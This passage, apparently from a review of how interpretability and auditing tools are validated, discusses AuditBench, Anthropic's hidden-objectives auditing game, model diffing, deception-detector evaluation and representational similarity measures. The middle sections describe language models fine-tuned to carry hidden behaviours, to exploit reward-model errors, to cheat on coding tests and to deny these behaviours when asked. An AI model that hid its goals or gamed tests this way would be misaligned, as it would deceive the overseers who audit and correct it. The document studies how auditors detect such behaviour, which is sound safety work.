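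Results can change even when the assumption holds. When Chanin changed how often the synthetic features were active or how much their strength varied, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. SCR would have seemed an excellent metric if tested only on the most favorable version. Anyone validating a metric this way should use several kinds of synthetic data, including some whose features are not fixed directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add such features to their benchmark, but they expect that deciding what counts as recovering them will be hard.

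## Language models with planted hidden behaviors

Most people who want interpretability tools want to use them on full-sized language models, but nobody can write out the correct circuits or features of such a model. Researchers can instead train a language model to behave in some unusual way and check whether a tool helps someone discover the behavior. AI safety researchers call these models "model organisms", after the laboratory animals that biologists study.

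### How researchers plant a behavior

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviors in the language model Llama 3.3 70B by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others depend on the context. One fine-tuned model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions.

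Each behavior was planted in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 invented documents that describe evaluators observing the behavior in a fictional AI called PRISM-4. The model then shows the behavior when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4.

At first, the models trained on documents admitted to their behavior on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations did so on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained the models not to admit it. They trained some to imitate conversations with the admissions edited out, and others with a method called KTO, which also uses the original admissions as examples of what to avoid. With 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them, AuditBench has 56 models.

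The training record shows which behavior each model should have, and tests confirmed that every model displays it more than the original Llama does. But nobody knows how the models produce these behaviors. Fine-tuning may have strengthened a few existing features or made small changes in many layers. Researchers can therefore use the models to test whether a tool helps people find hidden behaviors, but not whether a particular latent or circuit causes one.

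### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which human auditors examined one model. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training, in imitation of human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide its reasons. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

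Four teams investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. Three found the hidden aim, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. On the best team, one researcher took 90 minutes to search through SAE latents and find some that led to training documents about reward model errors. Anthropic later found that an ordinary semantic search with the same prompt found such documents equally well, so this success was weak evidence for SAEs. SAEs did have an advantage when the search started from an omelette recipe with chocolate. Semantic search found only more recipes, while some of the active latents were about reward model errors.

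### Success rates on AuditBench

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the audit as often as they like. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then submits ten guesses about its planted behavior. Another language model checks whether any of the guesses is right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 combinations of tools and ran 16 audits per model with each combination.

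The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone. The most successful tools used only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. Text completion has the model continue a piece of raw text, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. These tools made no difference when the agent had to write the inputs itself. When a second language model wrote many varied inputs for it, the success rate rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling.

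The interpretability tools included SAEs and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the tokens they would predict. They also included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and two kinds of steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change what the model writes. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

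| Planted with | Secrecy training | Change in success rate compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Interpretability tools helped only on the models that were easiest to audit. Text completion did far better on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%, probably because these models learned their behavior from raw text and tend to write more text like it. That makes the result less useful, since a model that acquired its behavior in some other way might have no such documents to reproduce.

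The best example for SAEs is a model that is skeptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with SAEs, and 14 with activation oracles. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model and 11 others to tune their tools, so these results may slightly overstate how well the tools work.

Repeated audits of one model aren't independent tests of a tool, just as latents from one network aren't independent, so it is safer to count behaviors than audits. On the easiest models, activation oracles and one kind of steering each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors. Ignoring ties, a useless tool would do at least that well about 40% of the time, so the count is little evidence that these tools help in general. They probably do help with certain behaviors, because some of the individual gains are much too large to be chance.

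### When a tool works but the agent fails

Sheshadri and colleagues also judged the tools' output directly, without the agent. Tools that revealed useful evidence in this check often failed to improve the audits. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the audits where the agent could use plain text completion, it never did. Other tools distracted it. When the agent received summaries from Petri, an automated system that tests models in many scenarios, it asked the model about a third as many questions as usual. In half of these audits, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, and overall success fell to 30.9%.

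The agent also failed to interpret useful clues. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

A success rate on AuditBench measures the tool and the agent together. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might succeed more often with the same tools, so researchers should compare the tools again when they change the agent.

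### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor who has the original model can look for differences between it and the fine-tuned one, which researchers call model diffing. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces two methods and tests them on AuditBench. One of them takes the difference between the models' weight matrices, ΔW, and splits it into simple parts in order of size:

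ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here each σ is the size of a part, and u and v are its directions. The method keeps only the largest part because it may contain the planted behavior. The method did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but about as well as the baseline on models trained on conversations.

The other method exaggerates the differences between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of a reference model, so that words the fine-tuned model would normally suppress appear in its output. It performed as well as the weight method. It also worked without the original model, by using a reference model with a safety prompt instead.

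In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run a model on ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning and list the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raises most often. On models with planted biases, the list included words related to about a third of the biases. In their main tests, though, the language model that judges which words are relevant is told what the fine-tuning was about. For almost any topic, a long list may contain a few words that seem relevant, so a judge should also check the same list for words related to a behavior that nobody planted.

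### How often do tools find something that isn't there?

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted one of three harmless behaviors in small language models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. To measure the noise floor, they judged the results for each behavior as if they had planted one of the others. Activation oracles rarely seemed to find the wrong behavior, but many logit lens results were no better than the noise floor.

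AuditBench can't easily measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted behavior. The agent also gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, so an agent that reports hidden behaviors in every model could still do well. The 2025 auditing game had the same problem with false alarms, since its only model had a hidden aim.

Audits sometimes produce false alarms. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models toward honesty, the models often produced false confessions of misalignment, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included three harmless models designed to look suspicious, and the auditors at first flagged all three.

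One easy improvement would be to count how often the agent's guesses about an AuditBench model match one of the other 13 behaviors. A better one would be to add a control for each model, fine-tuned on the same amount of similar data but without the behavior. The original Llama wouldn't be a sufficient control on its own, because a tool might respond to fine-tuning in general rather than to the planted behavior.

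Even a model without a planted behavior can behave in unusual ways. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviors they hadn't planted. In about a fifth of them, the model continued past its own message and wrote the user's next one. They traced this to a mistake in the KTO training data and retrained the affected models. The benchmark would have marked an agent wrong for correctly reporting this behavior. The other behaviors flagged by the scan almost never reappeared in attempts to reproduce them, so many were probably false alarms or rare accidents.

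False alarms matter most when hidden behaviors are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 1 model in 100 is affected, and that a tool flags 90% of affected models and 10% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 affected ones and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model is affected is

90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 8%

The separation AUC would be high, at 0.90, but AUC doesn't depend on how rare affected models are. If the tool flagged only 1% of clean models, the chance that a flagged model is affected would rise to about 48%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 clean models and get no false alarms. With 56 clean models and no false alarms, they could rule out only rates above about 5%.

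### Traces left by fine-tuning

Planted behaviors may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of random web texts. The average difference in activations often reveals the topic of the fine-tuning, even though the texts are unrelated to it. One model was trained on false baking facts. When the researchers added this difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about how to bake a cake. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

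The researchers suspect that the models overfit because all the training examples share a topic. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended behavior less well. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behavior showed it about equally often. With equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, activation oracles then became clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, clearly more accurate in two and about the same in four. In the earlier work, mixing may therefore have helped partly by weakening the behavior.

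Szablewski and colleagues found that a planted behavior is harder to identify after distillation, in which a new model learns from conversations written by one that already has the behavior. Activation oracles identified the behavior 16.3% of the time in distilled models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The distilled models showed the behavior about as often, so the difference must come from how they learned it. Testing a tool only on directly trained models can therefore create a kind of spectrum bias, because the behavior is unusually easy to detect in them.

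Fine-tuning can also make a behavior harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reexamined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities, with a correlation of 0.76 for a test of knowledge and 0.61 for the quality of ordinary conversation. The training method could affect both, so these correlations don't prove that losing these abilities hides the behavior. Still, a tool might fail on a model that has lost abilities and work on one that has kept them. The three retrained models that Sheshadri and colleagues checked kept about 95% of Llama's performance on tests of following instructions, but sometimes wandered off topic or made up facts.

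### Behaviors that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by studying behaviors that language models already have. Its system, CHIVE, looks for surprising responses to real users' prompts, edits the prompts and measures whether the behavior changes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function called randomNum, whose inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min", in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

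Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often a behavior occurs. They count the claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. The false claims had seemed plausible, so this test has the negative cases that AuditBench lacks.

An agent then reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent and Gemma as the model, the results on 1,294 claims were:

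| Information available to the agent | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and this also held for a second model and for agents from two other companies. One of those agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences, falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

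The tools changed the agent's answers, mostly toward predicting that an edit would have no effect. With the autoencoder, the agent accepted 19% of false claims, compared with 26% without it, but it also accepted only 63% of true claims, compared with 73%. The autoencoder reduced false acceptances mainly by making the agent more reluctant to accept any claim, so it didn't help the agent tell true claims from false ones.

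Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviors are easier because they put something in the activations that isn't in the prompt. An agent can find a model's secret word by looking for a concept that nobody has mentioned. In the randomNum example, the names and the mistake are both visible in the conversation, and the agent has to determine whether one causes the other. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the relevant cause for only 3 of 479 true claims.

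CHIVE differs from AuditBench in its task as well as in using natural rather than planted behaviors, since the agent has to predict the effect of an edit instead of finding an unknown behavior. Most of the behaviors in CHIVE are also fairly simple, and the agent could only read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself. But the tools had all helped in earlier tests on fine-tuned models, and Karvonen and colleagues reasonably conclude that causal claims based on these tools should be treated as only suggestive until experiments confirm them.

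### Why deception is hard to label

For some properties, researchers can't be sure which group a model belongs in. One such property is strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody yet has the confidently labeled examples needed to test a detector for it.

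A false statement alone doesn't show that a model is being strategically deceptive. Researchers can fine-tune a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but the model may have only learned a response to the name, without aiming to mislead Alice. A detector of strategic deception that doesn't flag this model might be working correctly.

Role-play causes similar confusion. In one test, the prompt tells the model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility and hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but it also described its posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. It may therefore have been writing a lie for a character without trying to deceive the reader.

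Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop that identity. Gemini may have believed it was answering honestly. If so, it would be a mistake to label the answer a lie because Gemini says something else in other conversations.

When researchers fine-tune a model, they know what they trained it to do but not what it believes or wants. They can learn more by testing it in different situations. If it misleads people only when it has reason to think they will believe it, strategic deception becomes a more plausible explanation than a fixed habit. Cases where a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive can be easier to label. But a detector tested only on those cases might be recognizing the written statement, and could miss a model that deceives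 without writing its intention down.

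## Similarity measures tested on models that differ by known amounts

Researchers can control how much two networks differ in some simple properties, for instance by shuffling a quarter, half or all of a network's training labels. They have used graded comparisons like this to test representational similarity measures, which score how alike the activations of two networks are. The results show how small a difference a measure can detect, which comparing trained networks with random ones does not. Deception is more complex, and nobody can yet build one model that is slightly deceptive and another that is twice as deceptive.

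### How the measures work

To compare two layers, researchers run both networks on the same n inputs and record the activations in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. They can't just subtract one matrix from the other, because the layers may differ in size and the fifth unit in one has no special connection to the fifth unit in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). After subtracting each unit's average, its linear version is

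CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 0 if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other. It is 1 if both layers arrange the inputs in the same way, even if one arrangement is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of units in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other, then averages the correlations. Procrustes distance rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Neuroscientists often use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how much each system's responses differ between the two inputs in every pair, then correlates these differences across the two systems.

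### Changes that matter and changes that don't

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). The reverse check on equivalent systems tests for specificity.

The specificity test compared BERT models trained from different seeds. Layer 7 of one model should be closer to layer 7 of another than to distant layers of its own model. CKA distinguished the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10, while Procrustes distance needed a gap of four or five layers. PWCCA, a weighted version of CCA, failed because it put the two layer 7s further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in the same model.

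One test of sensitivity removed directions from the activations of BERT's last layer, starting with those along which the activations varied least. A similarity measure counted as detecting the damage once it placed the damaged copy further from the original than it placed a model trained with a different random seed. The drop in a sentiment probe's accuracy, from 80% at the start, showed how much useful information had been lost by then.

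| Measure | Directions removed before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing gets 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its margin before CKA registered the damage.

CKA is insensitive here because the largest directions dominate it. Suppose a layer's activations have size 10 along one direction and size 3 along each of four others. Removing the four smaller directions removes 26% of the variance, but the CKA between the damaged and original layers is still

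100² / (100 × √(100² + 4 × 9²)) ≈ 0.98

The squared Procrustes distance, which runs from 0 to 2 for layers scaled to the same overall size, rises to 0.29. CKA can instead understate similarity when the directions with the most variance are noise. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that enough irrelevant noise can give otherwise identical representations a low CKA.

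Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with graded ones. They took the representation with the best performance on some task and checked whether others were further from it when they performed worse. The table gives the rank correlations for language models:

| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
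| Seed and directions removed | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both training seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

All three measures work when the layer changes, but none works well in the last two rows. One likely reason is that accuracy varied less between models on antonyms and numbers than on the misleading pairs, where it ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Procrustes distance has the best average over all the language tests at 0.58, only slightly above CKA at 0.56 and PWCCA at 0.54.

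The third row also weakens the original specificity test. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed behaved very differently on unusual sentences, and PWCCA tracked these differences best. So some of PWCCA's apparent oversensitivity to seeds may have been correct.

### Twenty-four measures and six tests

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, compared 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items). Their benchmark has six tests:

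| Test | What varies | What a good measure should find |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Training seed only | Less similarity between models with a larger gap in accuracy |
| Outputs | Training seed only | Less similarity between models whose predictions differ more |
| Random labels | Share of training labels that are random, from none to all | More similarity within a group than between groups |
| Shortcuts | How often an artificial clue in the training data gives away the label | More similarity within a group than between groups |
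| Augmentation | How heavily the training inputs are altered | More similarity within a group than between groups |
| Layers | Distance between two layers of one network | Less similarity between layers that are further apart |

Each of the three tests with groups used five models per group, each trained with a different seed. A measure's score was its AUPRC for distinguishing pairs of models from the same group from pairs that span two groups. Random guessing scores about 0.44 with two groups, because 20 of the 45 pairs come from the same group, and about 0.17 with five groups.

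No measure was consistently best. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. In a single test, CKA separated the shortcut groups perfectly for one image classifier (AUPRC 1.00) but scored only 0.38 for BERT.

Small differences were hard to detect here too. In the detailed results for one architecture and dataset of each kind, no measure's correlation with differences in accuracy exceeded 0.42. These correlations are rough because all 45 pairs come from ten models.

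A measure can pass one of these tests without comparing representations in any detail. One of the 24 compares only how tightly each model's activations cluster around their average direction. It scored 0.96 on the random-labels test with BERT, compared with 0.59 for CKA, but did badly on the shortcut and augmentation tests. Memorizing random labels apparently changes how tightly BERT's activations cluster. A researcher who ran only the random-labels test would have preferred this measure to CKA.

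Small changes to a measure can matter as much as the choice between measures. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first scale the activations to the same overall size. On random labels with BERT, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the one without scored 0.86.

Klabunde and colleagues checked that the models in each group behaved as intended, but they acknowledge that models can behave identically and still work differently inside. A measure could therefore score low because the models were grouped wrongly. Researchers already use both benchmarks to test new measures, as in *From Layers to Networks* (2026).

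### When the brain is a known network

Neuroscientists use similarity scores to argue that the brain works more like one kind of network than another. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this reasoning in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing the brain with an artificial network. They recorded activations from a target network with a known architecture, then asked which of six candidates matched it best. One candidate always had the target's architecture, usually with a different seed. The recordings had no measurement noise, so the task was much easier than with a real brain.

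One score used regression to predict each of the target's units from a candidate's activations. It identified the right architecture for most layers, but failed for several layers in three of the networks. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the best match was CORnet-S, which has them. A neuroscientist who got the same result for a brain area would have wrongly concluded that the area has recurrent connections.

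CKA always ranked the right architecture first, but others sometimes scored nearly as high. The margin grew when Han and colleagues used all of the target's units instead of a sample of 3,000. Real single-neuron recordings usually cover only a few hundred neurons.

They then removed the target's exact architecture from the comparison and asked only whether the target used convolution or attention. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with each target. The two families' scores overlapped in most layers. With CKA, the difference between families was not statistically significant in 7 of the 18 layers of one convolutional target.

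The scores compare responses, and networks with different architectures can respond similarly after training on the same photographs. Other details, such as a network's depth, also affect the scores and can hide the effect of convolution or attention. A high score is therefore evidence that two systems respond similarly, but only weak evidence that they have similar architectures.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, got a more encouraging result with 35 image models from six families. The probability that a pair from the same family scored higher than a pair from different families was 0.93 for RSA, 0.90 for Procrustes alignment and 0.81 for regression. They compared only layers close to the output, where Han and colleagues had found identification easier. They acknowledge that their test assumes families should differ, which may not always be true.

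Regression may do worst because it can freely reshape one network's activations to fit the other's. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether this freedom makes the correct model harder to identify under realistic noise. They fitted 20 image models to millions of human choices of the odd one out among three photographs, then used one model to simulate new choices as variable as people's. They refitted all 20 models to the simulated choices and checked whether the model that had generated the choices predicted them best.

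With 100,000 simulated choices, the model that generated them scored highest less than half the time. With 4.2 million, it still did so less than 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Giving every model the same number of adjustable values didn't improve these rates. Less flexible fitting made the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's choices. Flexible alignment maps create a similar problem for interchange intervention accuracy, which can be nearly perfect even for a random network.

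### The baseline and the preprocessing

A similarity score also needs the right baseline. If two layers each have d units, and all their activations are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, their average CKA over n inputs is about

d / (n + d)

Two unrelated layers of 1,000 units each would have a CKA of about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.09 on 10,000. Correlations between units in real networks usually make this bias smaller. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey, 2026) shows that no estimator of CKA can remove this kind of bias completely, although a closely related distance has an unbiased estimator.

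Han and colleagues also found that pictures of textures and noise identified networks less reliably than photographs did. This may be partly because they used only 135 of these pictures, compared with about 3,000 photographs. With so few inputs, wrong candidates can get high scores too.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) correct the baseline by shuffling which inputs go with which activations in one network. They repeat this 200 times and set the new zero at the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. Researchers who report the best match among many pairs of layers also have to find the best match in every shuffle, because deeper networks have more pairs that could score high by chance.

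The correction changed a prominent finding from earlier work, which had reported that language models become more similar to image models as they improve. For CKA, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. It stayed near 0.85 for a measure that checks only whether the same inputs are closest together in both models. Gröger and colleagues also planted a shared signal of varying strength in simulations, and the corrected measures detected stronger signals more often.

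Shuffling can't replace a comparison with a random network, because a random network also responds to the inputs and can pass this test.

Preprocessing can even change whether a trained or an untrained network scores higher. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, reexamined his earlier finding that an untrained network resembled the brain's primary visual cortex more closely than a trained one. Across 28 ways of running RSA on the same brain scans, the untrained network scored higher in 5, the trained one scored higher in 9, and 14 were inconclusive. The untrained network's advantage came mostly from a pattern of brain activity common to all the images, and removing that pattern reduced the advantage from 0.030 to 0.005. With regression, the trained network always scored higher than the untrained one, but a simple description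 of each image's brightness and contrast scored higher than both.

### A difference that most measures miss

Making a difference larger doesn't help if a measure ignores that kind of difference. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and added a penalty that pushed each neuron to specialize in one digit. Increasing the penalty made the neurons more specialized while accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. At the main setting, with 20 networks in each group, the similarity scores were:

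| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialized networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The last measure compares how neurons relate to one another, instead of how inputs do. Its success is unsurprising, because Bertram and colleagues proposed it for this purpose and the penalty changes almost exactly what it measures. The other measures' failure is more informative. CKA and Procrustes distance ignore rotations, and a rotation can spread one specialized neuron's activity over many neurons. Ignoring rotations is reasonable for claims about what information a layer contains, but not for claims about what individual neurons do. The specialized networks were also slightly worse at recognizing blurred digits, so the difference affected more than the neurons' labels.

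### Building a battery for another metric

Ding and colleagues suggest extending their approach to other interpretability tools, using collections of models with known differences to check the tools. Researchers could do this for any metric by arranging several comparisons from large to small. The separation AUCs in this example are invented:

| Comparison | Separation AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained and random networks | 1.00 |
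| Networks trained on correct labels and on half-random labels | 0.96 |
| Fully trained networks and checkpoints from halfway through training | 0.81 |
| Fully trained networks and checkpoints from just before the end | 0.54 |
| Networks and copies with their neurons reordered | 0.50 |

This metric could help someone decide whether a network had learned much from its training data, but not which of two networks near the end of training had learned more, a limit the first row alone would not have shown.

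Researchers need to rank the comparisons without using the metric, for example by how much the networks' performance differs. The comparisons should include different kinds of change as well as different amounts. If the metric is supposed to detect specialized neurons, researchers could vary Bertram and colleagues' penalty to find the weakest setting at which the metric still separates the groups.

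## Whether the test should be required

The best argument for requiring the known-groups test is that if a random network can match a model's score, the score is no evidence of what the model learned in training. This holds even when nobody can say how much the two scores should differ.

The test also takes fairly little extra work. A random copy needs no training or labeling, and most metrics take about as long to compute on the copy as on the original. SAEs are the main exception. At the 12 GPU hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues reported, testing one layer against 19 random copies would take nine and a half days on a single GPU. Researchers often skip even the quick comparisons. Barez and colleagues note that many papers claim gains in interpretability without a systematic comparison with random activations, single neurons or purely behavioral methods.

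Supporters of the test recommend different things. Heap and colleagues want "routine randomized baselines" and call the common SAE metrics useful but insufficient, but they don't ask anyone to abandon a metric that fails. Oikarinen and colleagues describe their label tests as necessary but not sufficient. They advise against relying on a failing metric alone, so researchers could still use it alongside others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that papers state their null models, uncertainty and scope, but calls correcting these artifacts "a low bar". An explanation can beat every random network and still be one of several incompatible explanations that fit the trained network equally well.

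The strictest wording comes from Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), who propose a shared system for auditing interpretability research in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They write that a circuit explanation "fails a minimum bar" if it survives when researchers randomize the labels or weights. They offer this as an example of a possible guideline, and say that nobody should adopt an auditing system before testing it in practice.

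### Objections and replies

A high score on a random network can be correct. Heap and colleagues accept that such a network performs a basic computation, such as preserving or strengthening the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE might describe this computation faithfully. But the score then supports only a narrower claim. An explanation can predict when a latent is active in a trained or a random network, whereas the claim that the latent reflects something learned depends on a difference between the two. The possibility of a correct high score is a good reason not to require every metric to separate trained networks from random ones, but people who make claims about learning can still be required to run the test.

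Many metrics are meant to rank methods on a single network. Someone choosing between two SAE designs for Gemma may not care about a Gemma with random weights, so comparing networks would be the wrong test. These metrics still need a known-groups test, but the groups should be better and worse explanations of the same network, such as correct and damaged descriptions of a neuron, or fully trained and partly frozen SAEs.

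Several circuits may fit a network equally well, so a metric that scores another circuit above the planted one may not be wrong. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing on networks where the mechanism is absent. If a network can't add, it has no working circuit for addition, so a metric that scores an addition circuit highly there is wrong. This doesn't help with networks that perform the task by another algorithm, because researchers first have to establish that the planted algorithm is absent.

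The objection that planted systems are unrealistic applies mainly to small purpose-built networks, because randomized copies of a real model have the same size and architecture as the original. Lan and colleagues suggest that a method should have to recover known mechanisms, such as those in networks compiled with Tracr, before anyone applies it to networks whose mechanisms are unknown. This is a sensible default, but it would be too strict as an absolute rule, because planting a mechanism can have side effects that make a good method fail.

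A more serious worry is that people will optimize their metrics to pass, which can happen without dishonesty. With five trained networks and five random ones, a useless metric has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking all the trained ones higher. Someone who tried 100 unrelated useless metrics would have about a 33% chance of finding at least one that did. Testing on fresh networks would usually expose a metric that had only been lucky, but not one that depends on the size of the weights. That would take a comparison the designers haven't prepared for, such as random networks with weights matched in size to those of the trained networks.

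Lan and colleagues recommend checking whether information about the test could have influenced a method's training, settings or prompts. If it could have, researchers should disclose this and repeat the test on data that is at least partly private. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly advise against scoring explanations on the data used to write them. These precautions help, but a published collection of test systems will probably still become less useful over time, and its maintainers should plan to replace it.

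The framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory research, which produces hypotheses instead of testing them, and studies of whether people find explanations usable. Both exemptions are reasonable. A finding that saliency maps help radiologists work faster is about radiologists, and it doesn't depend on what the maps look like for a random network. The exemption should end when researchers also claim that the maps show what the network uses. Similarly, a firm claim in a study's abstract shouldn't be exempt because the study is called exploratory.

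Some researchers would rather judge interpretability tools by whether they work. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define "working" and show that the benchmark resembles real use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null model or estimate of uncertainty.

Usefulness also doesn't show what a score means. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a hiring model that accurately predicts how long employees will stay. An employer might interpret a low forecast as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, but people also leave because of working conditions or better offers. The 2025 auditing game had a similar problem, because an ordinary semantic search worked as well as the winning team's search through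 SAE latents. Usefulness is the right thing to measure when it is the whole claim, and the baseline should be the simplest alternative tool, but a claim about what is inside the network needs other evidence.

### How much weight the test deserves

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for measures that social scientists compute from text, such as the novelty of an article, and makes the known-groups test optional. The protocol first requires a measure to be stable, then relies mainly on evidence of discriminant and incremental validity. A score has incremental validity if it improves predictions of the property beyond what simpler facts, such as a text's topic and length, already allow.

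One example is a score for how much gratitude a short comment expresses. Eight versions of the score separated comments that people had labeled as grateful from the rest with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.97, which would be an excellent known-groups result. But length, style and topic alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.966 and accounted for about 78% of the variation in the score. Adding the score raised the AUROC to 0.983, so it contributed some information beyond those features. The controls may be too strict, because the topic features come from word counts that presumably include "thanks", which is a sign of gratitude and not just a confound.

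The same analysis would be pointless for trained and random networks, because accuracy on the training task normally separates them perfectly and no metric could improve on that. Researchers can test for incremental validity only with groups that are similarly accurate, such as networks with different planted algorithms for the same task. This is a good reason not to treat a metric's ability to separate trained from random networks as strong evidence for the metric.

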